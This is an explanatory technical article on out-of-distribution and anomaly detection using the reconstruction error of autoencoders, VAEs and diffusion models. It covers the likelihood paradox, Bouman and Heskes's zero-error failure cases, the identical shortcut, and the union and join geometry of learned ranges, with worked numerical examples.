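# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by reconstruction error in generative models

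## What it means to detect unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Deployed models routinely receive such inputs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Every class is a dish, so without a safeguard the classifier will label the face as one, possibly with high confidence. A comparable mistake in a self-driving car can injure someone, so when the car's detector flags an unfamiliar input, it should issue a warning and hand control to the driver.

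One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to use a generative model, which learns to produce data resembling its training set. Engineers train the model to reproduce familiar inputs, then run each new input through it and flag the input if the copy is poor. The distance between an input and its copy is called the reconstruction error, and the simplest detectors of this kind use no other signal.

### The task and its neighbours

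The engineer starts with unlabelled in-distribution (ID) data, x₁ to x_N, and uses only this data to build a function S that gives any input a number, its out-of-distribution (OOD) score. In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) classify an input x as ID if S(x) is below a threshold λ, and as OOD otherwise. The engineer can also use ID data to choose λ. Setting it at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out ID inputs means that about 5% of familiar inputs will raise a false alarm. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out that the right level depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed anomalies. A hospital may accept many false alarms to miss fewer diseases, while an operator who monitors a large stream of data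 may not.

This setting is unsupervised as Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) define the term in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, meaning that the detector needs only ID data. They call a detector supervised if it needs anything more, whether class labels for the ID data or sample OOD inputs. The argument against relying on sample OOD inputs is that nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, mention medical seizures, which are rare, and inputs that an adversary designs after the detector is in place. Ruff and colleagues report that even a few labelled anomalies improve detection significantly, so the unsupervised setting is harder, and engineers work in it because they lack examples. It also assumes that the training set is clean, because undetected anomalies in the data distort the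 boundary of what counts as familiar.

Much of the relevant work appears under other names. Anomaly detection looks for departures from a predefined normality, and "normal" in its papers corresponds to ID in this field. *Deep One-Class Classification Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) defines one-class classification as training with samples of the normal class only, and describes an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a typical method for it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues separate these problems by what shifts between training and test. In a covariate shift, the appearance of the data changes while the classes stay the same. In a semantic shift, new classes appear. Anomaly detection covers both covariate shifts, such as a cut in a carpet's weave, and semantic shifts, such as a dog among cats. OOD detection, a term that dates from 2017, mostly concerns new classes and usually involves a classifier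 that must stay accurate on the old ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues exempt density-based methods from that requirement.

These distinctions change very little about how a reconstruction detector works. The model trains on whatever counts as normal, and its reconstruction error is the score. The difficulty of the test does change. An anomaly-detection benchmark may take one handwritten digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies, whereas an OOD benchmark commonly takes one whole dataset as ID and a different dataset as OOD. Ruff and colleagues treat anomaly, outlier and novelty as one thing because they consider the methods for finding them essentially the same.

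### Three models that reconstruct

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps an input x to a latent code z, a list of numbers that describes the input, and the decoder maps z back to a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over the training set. At test time, ‖x − x̂‖² is the OOD score. With no restriction on the code, the best solution is the identity map, which copies every input perfectly and so gives every input a score of 0. Autoencoders therefore need a bottleneck, which in the standard design is a code much shorter than the input. A linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the classical method for summarising data by its directions of greatest variance. Suppose the training points lie along the diagonal of a plane and the code is a single number. The linear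 autoencoder then reconstructs (3, 3) exactly, with error 0, but maps (3, 1) to (2, 2), the nearest point on the diagonal, with squared error 2.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a distribution instead of a fixed code. Its encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and its decoder reconstructs the input from a random draw from that Gaussian. The training loss adds to the squared error a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) that pulls the code distributions towards a standard Gaussian. Minimising the sum maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. Either the reconstruction error alone or the whole bound can therefore serve as the detection score, and the choice matters if likelihood may be unreliable.

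A diffusion model learns to remove noise. From a clean input x₀ it starts with a noised version at step t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases to the last step T, which is often 1,000. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, the noised image is the original with its pixel values halved, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Researchers commonly train a network to predict ε from xₜ, then use it to remove noise in many small steps until an image remains. These steps produce a new sample when they start from pure noise, but they produce something like the input when they start from a partly noised version of it, so the model can be used for reconstruction. Graham and colleagues regard the noise as an external bottleneck that the user sets after training, whereas an autoencoder's bottleneck is part of its architecture.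 The equation also applies to a vector of features extracted from an image, which is how Yang, Cheng and colleagues use it.

Detectors built on any of these models assume that ID inputs are reconstructed more accurately than OOD inputs. The usual argument for this is geometric. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and may lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of far lower dimension. A model with a limited code must use that code to describe the surface, so an input off the surface should come back displaced, as (3, 1) did. The argument has a gap because the training loss includes only ID data. Training reduces the error on familiar inputs, but nothing in the loss requires the error to be high on other inputs.

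### Scoring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

A small example illustrates two metrics that recur in the literature. Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three OOD inputs errors of 3.5, 5 and 6.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Here there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The OOD errors 5 and 6 exceed all four ID errors, and 3.5 exceeds all but the ID error of 4. So 11 of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is inverted, with OOD inputs usually having lower reconstruction errors than ID inputs.

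FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. An accepted OOD input counts as a false positive because ID is the positive class. With only four ID inputs, the detector must accept all four to reach 95%, so the threshold must be just above 4. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 3.5, so FPR95 is one in three, or 0.33.

One unusual input can affect AUROC and FPR95 differently. If the ID error of 4 were 40 instead, as might happen with a single odd but legitimate photograph, AUROC would drop to 0.75 (9 of 12 pairs). FPR95 would become 1, because any threshold loose enough to accept that photograph would also accept every OOD input. AUROC summarises all thresholds, so it is convenient for comparing papers but less informative for someone who has to run a detector at one threshold.

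### Density, the rival idea

Autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input, date from the 1980s. In an early analysis, Bourlard and Kamp (1988) related them to singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation behind principal component analysis. Autoencoders were first used for compression, but Ruff and colleagues also count reconstruction models among the earliest neural approaches to anomaly detection. Sakurada and Yairi (2014) were among those who later used autoencoder errors to detect anomalies. Bishop (1994) proposed a different method, which estimates the probability density of the training data and makes no prediction for an input whose density is low.

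For a long time nobody could estimate the density of images well enough to use it to detect unfamiliar ones. Deep generative models changed that, and density then looked like a more principled choice than reconstruction error. A density must integrate to one over the whole space, so raising it on the training data has to lower it elsewhere, a constraint that a reconstruction loss lacks. Density was also attractive in practice because reconstruction detectors need a bottleneck of the right size. Graham and colleagues think this need for tuning is a likely reason why researchers had neglected reconstruction detectors.

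The density approach then failed on what looked like an easy case. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower means more likely. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers, which were not in the training data, came out more likely by about 3,300 bits per image. Choi and colleagues found the same failure at about the same time.

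Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same effect with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers (SVHN) does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Reversing the score does not solve the problem. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow's likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which reversing the score would raise to 0.917. But the same likelihood separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, which the reversal would reduce to zero.

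### Explanations for the failure

An early explanation starts from the fact that a high-dimensional distribution can be densest where samples almost never fall. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions. The density peaks at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, at distance √784 = 28 from it, where the density is lower by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, concluded that a detector should test whether an input belongs to this set, and so flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low.

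This repair works only in part. When Graham and colleagues ran a single-image version of the test on a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.886 on the house numbers of SVHN but 0.403, worse than chance, on the celebrity faces of CelebA. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) identify a weakness of a related test that checks only an input's distance from the origin in the latent space. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) lies at exactly the typical distance, though a Gaussian would very rarely produce it. Choi and colleagues also doubted the theory. According to it, their Glow model should have placed CIFAR-10 in a shell of radius 55.4, but the mean radii they measured for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA were between 42 and 54. Their alternative score was the average log-likelihood over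 several models minus its variance, and they reported that it recognised house numbers as OOD. But when Graham and colleagues repeated this with an ensemble of five Glow models, they got an AUROC of 0.060.

Serrà and colleagues proposed something simpler: likelihood mostly measures how plain an image is. They took images of pure noise, averaged them over larger and larger blocks until each was a single flat colour, and watched the likelihood climb as the images got simpler. Next they compressed images from a dozen datasets with ordinary lossless software such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9. At that strength the compressed file size would rank the images almost as the neural network does. Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

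S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raises the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, the corrected AUROC is 0.736 with Glow and only 0.535 with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. The correction therefore removes the gross error, but similar datasets remain hard to tell apart. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that diffusion models have the same bias and that a similar correction helps.

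Complexity predicts which datasets will cause trouble, but it doesn't explain why a model never generates house numbers if it assigns them such high likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that likelihood is a density, and the probability of generating something is density multiplied by volume. Its toy example has two clouds of points in three dimensions. The ID cloud is a flat disc, with spread σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The OOD cloud is a needle, with spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and has a very small share δ of the probability. The needle's centre is denser than the disc's whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the needle is ten times as dense at its centre, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it.

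Simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can put high density on them while giving them almost no probability. It cannot do this for data that vary in more directions than its training set, because they would also receive substantial probability and the model would generate them. This explains why the failure occurs with simpler data but not with more complex data. Kamkari and colleagues use this idea in a detector that accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it also extends in many directions. The number of these directions is called the local intrinsic dimension. Their account shows how a model can put high density on unseen data, but not why it would do so for house numbers in particular. For that they rely on earlier findings that invertible networks such as Glow respond mainly to local correlations between neighbouring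 pixels, which house numbers and animal photographs share. They call the idea that other generative models behave the same way a hypothesis.

Reconstruction error avoids the strict form of the paradox because it is a distance and involves no density. The complexity bias is harder to avoid, because the squared error in a VAE is one of the two terms of the likelihood bound, and images that compress easily are often easy to reconstruct. In Graham and colleagues' comparison, a plain autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 was even worse than Glow's likelihood at ranking the house numbers.

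## Why an autoencoder can reconstruct inputs it never saw

An autoencoder's training loss measures error only on training examples, so its error on other inputs can be high or low. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) uses the term "outlier reconstruction" for the failure in which a network learns to reproduce both its training examples and inputs from regions where training data are rare or absent.

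In a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (2025), Bouman and his supervisor, Tom Heskes, describe a worst case in which an input lies far from all the training data but has a reconstruction error no higher than that of the best-reconstructed training example. A detector would rank such an input as at least as familiar as anything in the training set. Bouman and Heskes prove that these inputs always exist for linear models, but for the nonlinear networks that engineers use, they rely on a simple constructed case and experiments.

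### Zero error at any distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs a point by projecting it onto the subspace spanned by the few directions it retains. A point in this subspace is its own projection, so its reconstruction error is zero however far it is from the training data.

Suppose the training data lie on the line y = x between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and PCA keeps one direction. The point (100, 100) is on the line, so PCA returns it unchanged with an error of 0, although the nearest training point is about 140 units away. The point (1, 0) is only about 0.7 units from the line. PCA maps it to (0.5, 0.5), which is off by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The detector therefore scores the nearby point as more anomalous than the distant one. The point (100, 99) also has an error of 0.25, because the error depends only on the distance from the line.

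The general proof is short. Write an input x as a row of n numbers, and let V be the matrix whose d columns are the retained directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The encoder computes the code xV and the decoder multiplies the code by Vᵀ, so the reconstruction is xVVᵀ. Now pick any code c and construct the point a = cVᵀ. Its reconstruction is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

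because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is zero for every c, and c can be as long as we like. By Pythagoras, the distance from a to a training point x satisfies

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − xVVᵀ‖² + ‖a − xVVᵀ‖²

The first term is fixed, while the second grows without limit as *c* gets longer. Moving away from one training point could bring *a* closer to another, so Bouman starts from the outer edge of the projected data and moves outwards, which increases the distance to every training point.

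Linear autoencoders have the same problem. After optimal training, the encoder's weights equal VC and the decoder's equal C⁻¹Vᵀ, where C is some invertible matrix. C and C⁻¹ cancel, so the network computes xVVᵀ, as PCA does. With a one-number code, for example, the encoder might double the code and the decoder halve it. Extra linear layers make no difference, since their product is a single matrix. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, only shift the subspace so that it passes through the mean of the data.

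According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, reconstruction error should ideally rise as the density of the training data falls. When PCA fits a line to the data, the error rises as a point moves away from the line, but not as it moves along the line, even far beyond the training data. For example, if two pressure gauges normally rise and fall together, a hundredfold surge in both would stay on the line and pass as normal.

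Still, most points far from the training data don't lie in the subspace. The point (100, 0) has a mean squared error of 2,500, and a detector would catch it easily. The zero-error points matter most if real anomalies vary in the same directions as the training data, or if an attacker looks for such points to evade a detector, a possibility Bouman mentions.

### ReLU and sigmoid units

Practical autoencoders apply a nonlinear function after most layers, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. To see how this affects the result for PCA, suppose the training points lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the code is the average of the two coordinates with negative values set to zero, and the decoder outputs the code as both coordinates. This network perfectly reconstructs every training point and any other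 point on the same line with positive coordinates, such as (100, 100). But the ReLU sets the code to 0 for points on the line with negative coordinates, so (−100, −100) comes back as (0, 0), with a mean squared error of 10,000.

A larger network has many such units, and each is either active or inactive for a given input. Wherever the pattern of active units stays the same, the autoencoder computes a fixed linear map plus a constant. Zhou (2022) writes this as Γx + B in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Bouman's intuition is that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the map that holds at the edge continues outwards. The error there depends on how closely the encoder and decoder match. If the map returned points 1% short, (1, 1) would have a mean squared error of 0.0001 and (100, 100) an error of 1. A slight mismatch can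 therefore make a very distant input detectable, so the region of low error may extend a long way but still be finite.

To see where such regions appear, Bouman trained small autoencoders on points in a plane, where he could compute the error at every location. One dataset was a single Gaussian cloud of 100 points, another had two such clouds, and a third had 100 points scattered around a parabola. Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, so the code was a single number. For the parabola he also tried a deeper network with up to 100 units in a layer. He counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect reconstruction.

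With ReLU units and a single cloud of training points, the autoencoder reconstructed inputs almost perfectly in a region well outside the data. The error there was lower than in much of the area the training points occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder matched less well, but some errors were still low enough to cause trouble. The low-error regions were even larger for the parabola, and the deeper network had them too. In all these cases the network extrapolates, continuing a pattern past the last training point.

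The ReLU network failed differently on the two clouds. It reconstructed points well in part of the gap between them, where there was no training data. This is interpolation, and Bouman suspects that the units responsible had barely changed from their random starting values.

Sigmoid units behave differently because a sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1 and levels off at both ends. On the single cloud, the sigmoid network's low-error region followed the main direction of the data and ended near the outermost samples, so the network did not extrapolate. Interpolation was still a problem with two clouds, because a strip of low error ran between them at right angles to the main direction. Over a substantial area of the strip, the error was lower than for many training points, though nowhere was it lower than for all of them.

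From these experiments Bouman generalises that extrapolation is worst with activation functions that have a kink, such as the ReLU, and milder with smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which are harder to train in deep networks. Two functions are weak evidence for a general rule, and the sigmoid probably extrapolates less because it levels off rather than because it is smooth. Softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, is smooth but grows almost linearly for large inputs, so it should extrapolate much as the ReLU does.

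### A false digit from an empty part of the latent space

Bouman then moved to images, using the MNIST handwritten digits. His convolutional autoencoder had two layers in the encoder and two in the decoder, with ReLU units in every layer except the last, where a sigmoid kept every pixel between 0 and 1. This limit should make extrapolation harder. The latent space had only two dimensions, so he could plot it.

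Bouman tested an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. He laid a grid over the latent space, decoded each grid point into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. He then mapped the errors and plotted the codes of the training images on the same map. The 4s and 5s formed separate groups with the 7s between them. Errors mostly grew with distance from these groups, but a patch around the point (−4.2, −5.2), outside the training codes, had very low error.

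The image decoded from that point has some features of the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, whereas the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. (These are presumably sums over the 784 pixels, since a mean squared error over pixels between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The ratio, about 600, is the same either way.) A threshold high enough to accept even one training image would also accept this false digit.

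A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, interpolated between the two classes. Bouman found a tiny region of low error where they met in the latent space, and a point from it decoded to a mixture of a 0 and a 1. This mixture had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a training image was 1.61. Real digits with codes close to this region were not reconstructed well. The same network had another low-error area at the edge of the 1s, with few training images nearby, but this area decoded to a slanted 1. Most people would accept a slanted 1 as normal, so reconstructing inputs beyond the training data is not always a mistake.

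The gap between 0.014 and 8.47 is misleadingly large because the test favours decoded images. A model's learned range is the set of all outputs it can produce. With a two-number code, this range is at most a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. A real handwritten 4 will almost never lie exactly on this surface, so it almost always has some error. A decoded image always lies on the surface, and its error is close to zero whenever the encoder recovers the code that produced it. The map shows that the encoder does not manage this everywhere, so the result was not guaranteed. But the experiment compares the model's own outputs with natural images, so it does not measure how often a natural anomaly would fall in a region that the model reconstructs well.

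In Bouman's experiments, the failure did not appear in every run. It depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal, and low-error regions sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. He treats this instability as part of the problem, because an engineer who has no anomalies to test on cannot tell whether a particular network will fail. He advises searching for false negatives before using a detector. A grid is enough for a two-dimensional latent space, and for larger ones he suggests projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method for finding adversarial inputs.

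Bouman's thesis, defended in April 2025, concludes that autoencoders are unreliable anomaly detectors. The proof and the false digits are enough to show this if "unreliable" means that low error doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar, but they don't show that autoencoders usually perform badly. The thesis lists the work with Heskes only as a preprint, but later researchers have used it. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.866 for a "Bouman-Heskes baseline", 0.893 for a higher-capacity autoencoder, and 0.929 for the best variant, which combined several changes. An autoencoder can thus rank most anomalies correctly and still have blind spots that a deliberate search would find.

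### The identical shortcut

The simplest of the earlier explanations for why autoencoders reconstruct anomalies is that the network learns to copy its input. You, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, call this the "identical shortcut". They wanted one model to find defects in all 15 categories of MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial photographs, instead of a separate model for each. Their networks reconstruct features that a pre-trained image network extracts from each photograph.

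An autoencoder can reconstruct inputs it never saw if it learns to copy its input. You et al. explain this with a single fully connected layer, y = xw + b, whose output has the same size as its input. Training pushes y towards x, and the easiest solution is for w to approach the identity matrix and b to approach zero. The layer then copies normal and anomalous features equally well. A convolutional layer can do the same. In a transformer, You et al. add a learned query q, and the output becomes softmax(qxᵀ/√C)x, where C is the number of channels. To copy the input, the softmax term would have to be close to the identity matrix, which requires q to match x closely. Since q is fixed after training on normal samples, it should not match anomalous ones. Removing the query lowered detection performance by 18.1 percentage points.

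The main evidence from You and colleagues comes from training curves. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer on all 15 categories together and measured AUROC every 10 epochs (passes through the training data). In all three, AUROC peaked and then fell while the training loss kept shrinking, though the fall was much smaller for the transformer than for the other two, where it was sharp. An engineer couldn't use these curves to stop training at the peak, because computing AUROC requires anomalies. When they instead trained a separate fully connected network for each category, detection kept improving as the loss fell. They conclude that a network is more likely to learn to copy its input as the normal data become more varied, because learning many kinds of object is harder than learning to copy.

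Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that an autoencoder cannot learn to copy every input if its bottleneck is narrow enough. Suppose one linear layer compresses D features into a code of d numbers and another expands the code back to D. The layers copy every input only if the product of their weight matrices is the D × D identity matrix. That gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights, so Cai and colleagues argue that copying is impossible when d is less than D/2. Their conclusion is correct, but any d below D already rules out copying, because the product has rank at most d and the identity matrix has rank D.

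Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a narrow bottleneck can still reconstruct some anomalies. They describe an abnormal scan as a healthy image plus a lesion. The ideal code would contain all the information in the healthy image and none about the lesion, but training on healthy scans ensures only that the healthy information is present. Any spare capacity in the code can carry information about the lesion.

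One remedy is to shrink the code so that it can hold little information. On the RSNA chest X-rays, cutting the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.729. On brain tumour scans, the best size was 32 numbers, with an AUROC of 0.871, and cutting the code to 4 numbers reduced AUROC to 0.708. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, also reports that the best size differs between datasets and tends to be larger when the normal images vary more.

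In the MNIST experiment, Bouman's autoencoder reconstructed a false digit almost perfectly from a code of only two numbers. A network with ordinary continuous layers cannot copy arbitrary 784-pixel images through two numbers, so the identical shortcut cannot be the cause in his networks, and it is not necessary for the failure in general. It may still explain what You and colleagues saw, since the layers in their analysis have no bottleneck. Bouman's network does copy its input on parts of a two-dimensional surface, and it can reconstruct false digits because this surface extends beyond the real ones.

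### Shared features and faint inputs

The MNIST experiment shows that a learned range can include images unlike the training data, but the examples found were artificial. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for why real images from another dataset can be reconstructed too. Hierarchical VAEs have several layers of latent variables. The lowest layers tend to represent details such as edges, while the highest represent what the image shows.

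Havtorn and colleagues trained one of these models on MNIST and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. When they fed the same images to both, the models' internal representations correlated strongly in the early layers and less strongly in later ones. The clothing model also reconstructed handwritten digits surprisingly well, although it had never trained on any. They conclude that the lowest latent variables learn generic features, such as edges, that can describe many kinds of image, and that digits differ from clothing only in higher-level features related to meaning.

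Havtorn and colleagues tested this by withholding the low-level information. Normally the encoder computes every layer of the code from the input. They had it compute only the higher layers, and the model generated the lower ones from those. Reconstructions then looked more like typical training images. In a model trained on celebrity faces, sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The model trained on clothing made digits look increasingly like clothing, so their reconstructions got worse. Familiar images also lost some detail, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images became clearer.

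This suggested a detection score. Let L be the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood, and let L^{>k} be the bound when the model generates the lowest k layers itself. The score is

LLR^{>k}(x) = L(x) − L^{>k}(x)

A high value means that the model fits the input well only when it uses the input's own low-level details, which suggests that the input is OOD. The subtraction matters because the lowest latent variables dominate the ordinary bound, since they have the most dimensions, but carry little information about what the image shows.

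The two-dimensional MNIST experiment does not rule this explanation out. The false digit shared features with real digits, as we would expect if the explanation were correct, but Bouman did not compare features between models. Bouman's proof shows that a learned range can extend past the training data, while Havtorn and colleagues help to explain which natural images fall within it.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2019) argue that high-capacity generative models can reconstruct images with low pixel variance even when the images are OOD. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs that generates images by roughly reversing the steps of a convolutional classifier. The images it gave the highest likelihood tended to have dull backgrounds, and those it gave the lowest had strong contrast. Reconstruction error dominates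 the likelihood in this model, and that error tends to be small when an image's pixels are all close to the average.

Zhou makes a related argument that weak inputs tend to have small reconstruction errors. His autoencoder reconstructs a classifier's internal activations instead of pixels, and these tend to be weaker for OOD inputs. He shows that the largest possible error is roughly proportional to the length of the input vector. In the PCA example, the point (1, 0) has a mean squared error of 0.25, while (0.1, 0), in the same direction, has an error of only 0.0025. Both reconstructions miss by about 71% of the input's length. In the extreme case, an autoencoder without bias terms reconstructs an input of all zeros perfectly. Zhou normalises the distance so that weak inputs gain no advantage. Bouman did not measure activations, so his experiment neither supports nor excludes this explanation.

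Zhou also identifies when reconstruction error can be trusted. If an OOD input has a code like those of the training data, a good decoder turns that code into something resembling the training data, so the error should be large. If the code lies outside the region that the training codes occupy, the decoder may still reconstruct the input accurately. For example, the small ReLU network encodes the point (100, 100) as 100, while the training codes lie between 0 and 1. Checking whether the code falls within that range would detect this input, even though its reconstruction error does not.

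Interpolation is harder to detect this way, because a code in the gap between two clusters can lie well within the overall range. Zhou forces the training codes into a restricted space and keeps tightening it during training until they fill most of it, so that few gaps remain. But if the space becomes too small, the decoder can no longer reconstruct familiar images either.

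## The trade-off between reconstruction quality and a compact representation

Compressing the latent space makes familiar images harder to reconstruct, so Zhou aims to compress it as far as possible while keeping enough power to rebuild the ID data. Yang, Cheng and colleagues call this the "key dilemma" of generative detectors. The latent space should be small enough to capture only what is exclusive to ID images, but it must also hold enough information to rebuild a large collection of images from many categories. In their view, autoencoders, VAEs and generative adversarial networks (GANs, which train an image generator against a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones) cannot always do both.

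A model can in principle reconstruct ID inputs well and still have a compact representation, meaning that its learned range covers the ID data and little else. Ideally, the range would consist of exactly the possible ID images, and the model would reconstruct every input as the nearest of them. ID inputs would then have an error of zero, and all other inputs would have a positive error.

The conflict arises in practice because a detector learns from a finite sample of in-distribution images but must also reconstruct new ones, and the generalisation that makes this possible can extend to out-of-distribution images. The size of the latent space controls how much information gets through, but not which information. Zhou adds that working with pixels makes the problem worse. To rebuild a high-resolution photograph, the decoder must recover many details that are irrelevant to whether the photograph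 is in-distribution, and the latent space has to grow to hold them.

### Union, join and meet

Mehmet Yamaç and colleagues describe both ways of missing the ideal in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*. They treat the ID data as several components, such as one for each kind of digit, and approximate each locally by a flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). The union of these subspaces is the set of points that lie in at least one of them. The join is everything they span together, and the meet is what they all have in common.

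In this example, the ID data lie on the x and y axes of three-dimensional space. The union is the pair of axes, the join is the plane that contains them, and the meet is the origin, where they cross. The table gives the distance of three inputs from each of these sets.

| Input | Status | Distance from meet | Distance from union | Distance from join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | ID | 1 | 0 | 0 |
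| (1, 1, 0) | OOD | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | OOD | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a model's learned range has grown from a union of lines to their join, the plane they span, the model reconstructs (1, 1, 0) perfectly and fails to flag it as OOD. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. The model still flags (0, 0, 1), which lies off the plane. If every OOD input lay in the plane, all inputs, including in-distribution ones, would have zero reconstruction error, and AUROC would be 0.5.

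If the range has instead shrunk to the intersection, the model returns the origin for every input. The familiar point (1, 0, 0) then has an error of 1 and can raise a false alarm. The point (5, 0, 0) is just as familiar but has an error of 5, while the outlier (1, 1, 0) has an error of only 1.41, so the score can rank a familiar point as more anomalous than an outlier.

The union is the best range for a model that must reproduce all the ID data. Any such range contains the union, and adding points to a range can only bring an outlier's nearest match closer. This argument is about distance to the learned range, which equals the reconstruction error only if the model returns the nearest point in that range. Yamaç and colleagues assume this as an ideal, but a real autoencoder may return a point further away, which makes the error larger than the distance.

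The subspaces are also only local approximations. The x axis is infinite, so if every point on it counted as ID, (100, 0, 0) would be ID even if the training data stopped at (1, 0, 0). Bouman's distant points with zero error would then be ID by definition. The geometry therefore describes interpolation between components better than extrapolation beyond the end of one.

### Why a linear model cannot stop at the union

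A linear map P satisfies P(a + b) = P(a) + P(b). If it reproduces (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it must also reproduce their sum, (1, 1, 0). The same holds for every weighted combination of the two, so the map reproduces the entire plane. In general, the range of a linear map is a subspace, and the join is the smallest subspace that contains the union. A linear autoencoder that preserves the union must therefore also preserve the join. The join is larger than the union unless the union is already a subspace, as when the ID data lie on one line.

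A nonlinear map, unlike a linear one, can reproduce the x and y axes exactly without reproducing the rest of the plane they span. For example, a map that keeps whichever of the x and y coordinates is larger in absolute value and sets everything else to zero sends (3, 1, 0) to (3, 0, 0), an error of 1. But nonlinearity doesn't make a model likely to learn such a map, because the training loss is zero whether the map's range is the two axes or the whole plane.

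Yamaç and colleagues checked this on toy data with the same layout, two ID subspaces that span a plane and cross only at the origin. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code learned the join, which is the whole plane. Its mean error was 0.143 on ID test points and 0.136 on outliers, and its AUROC was 0.456. A ReLU autoencoder with the same code size came close to learning the union of the two subspaces. Its mean error was 0.244 on ID test points and 1.624 on outliers, and its AUROC was 1.000. The ReLU autoencoder was therefore the better detector, although it reconstructed ID points less accurately.

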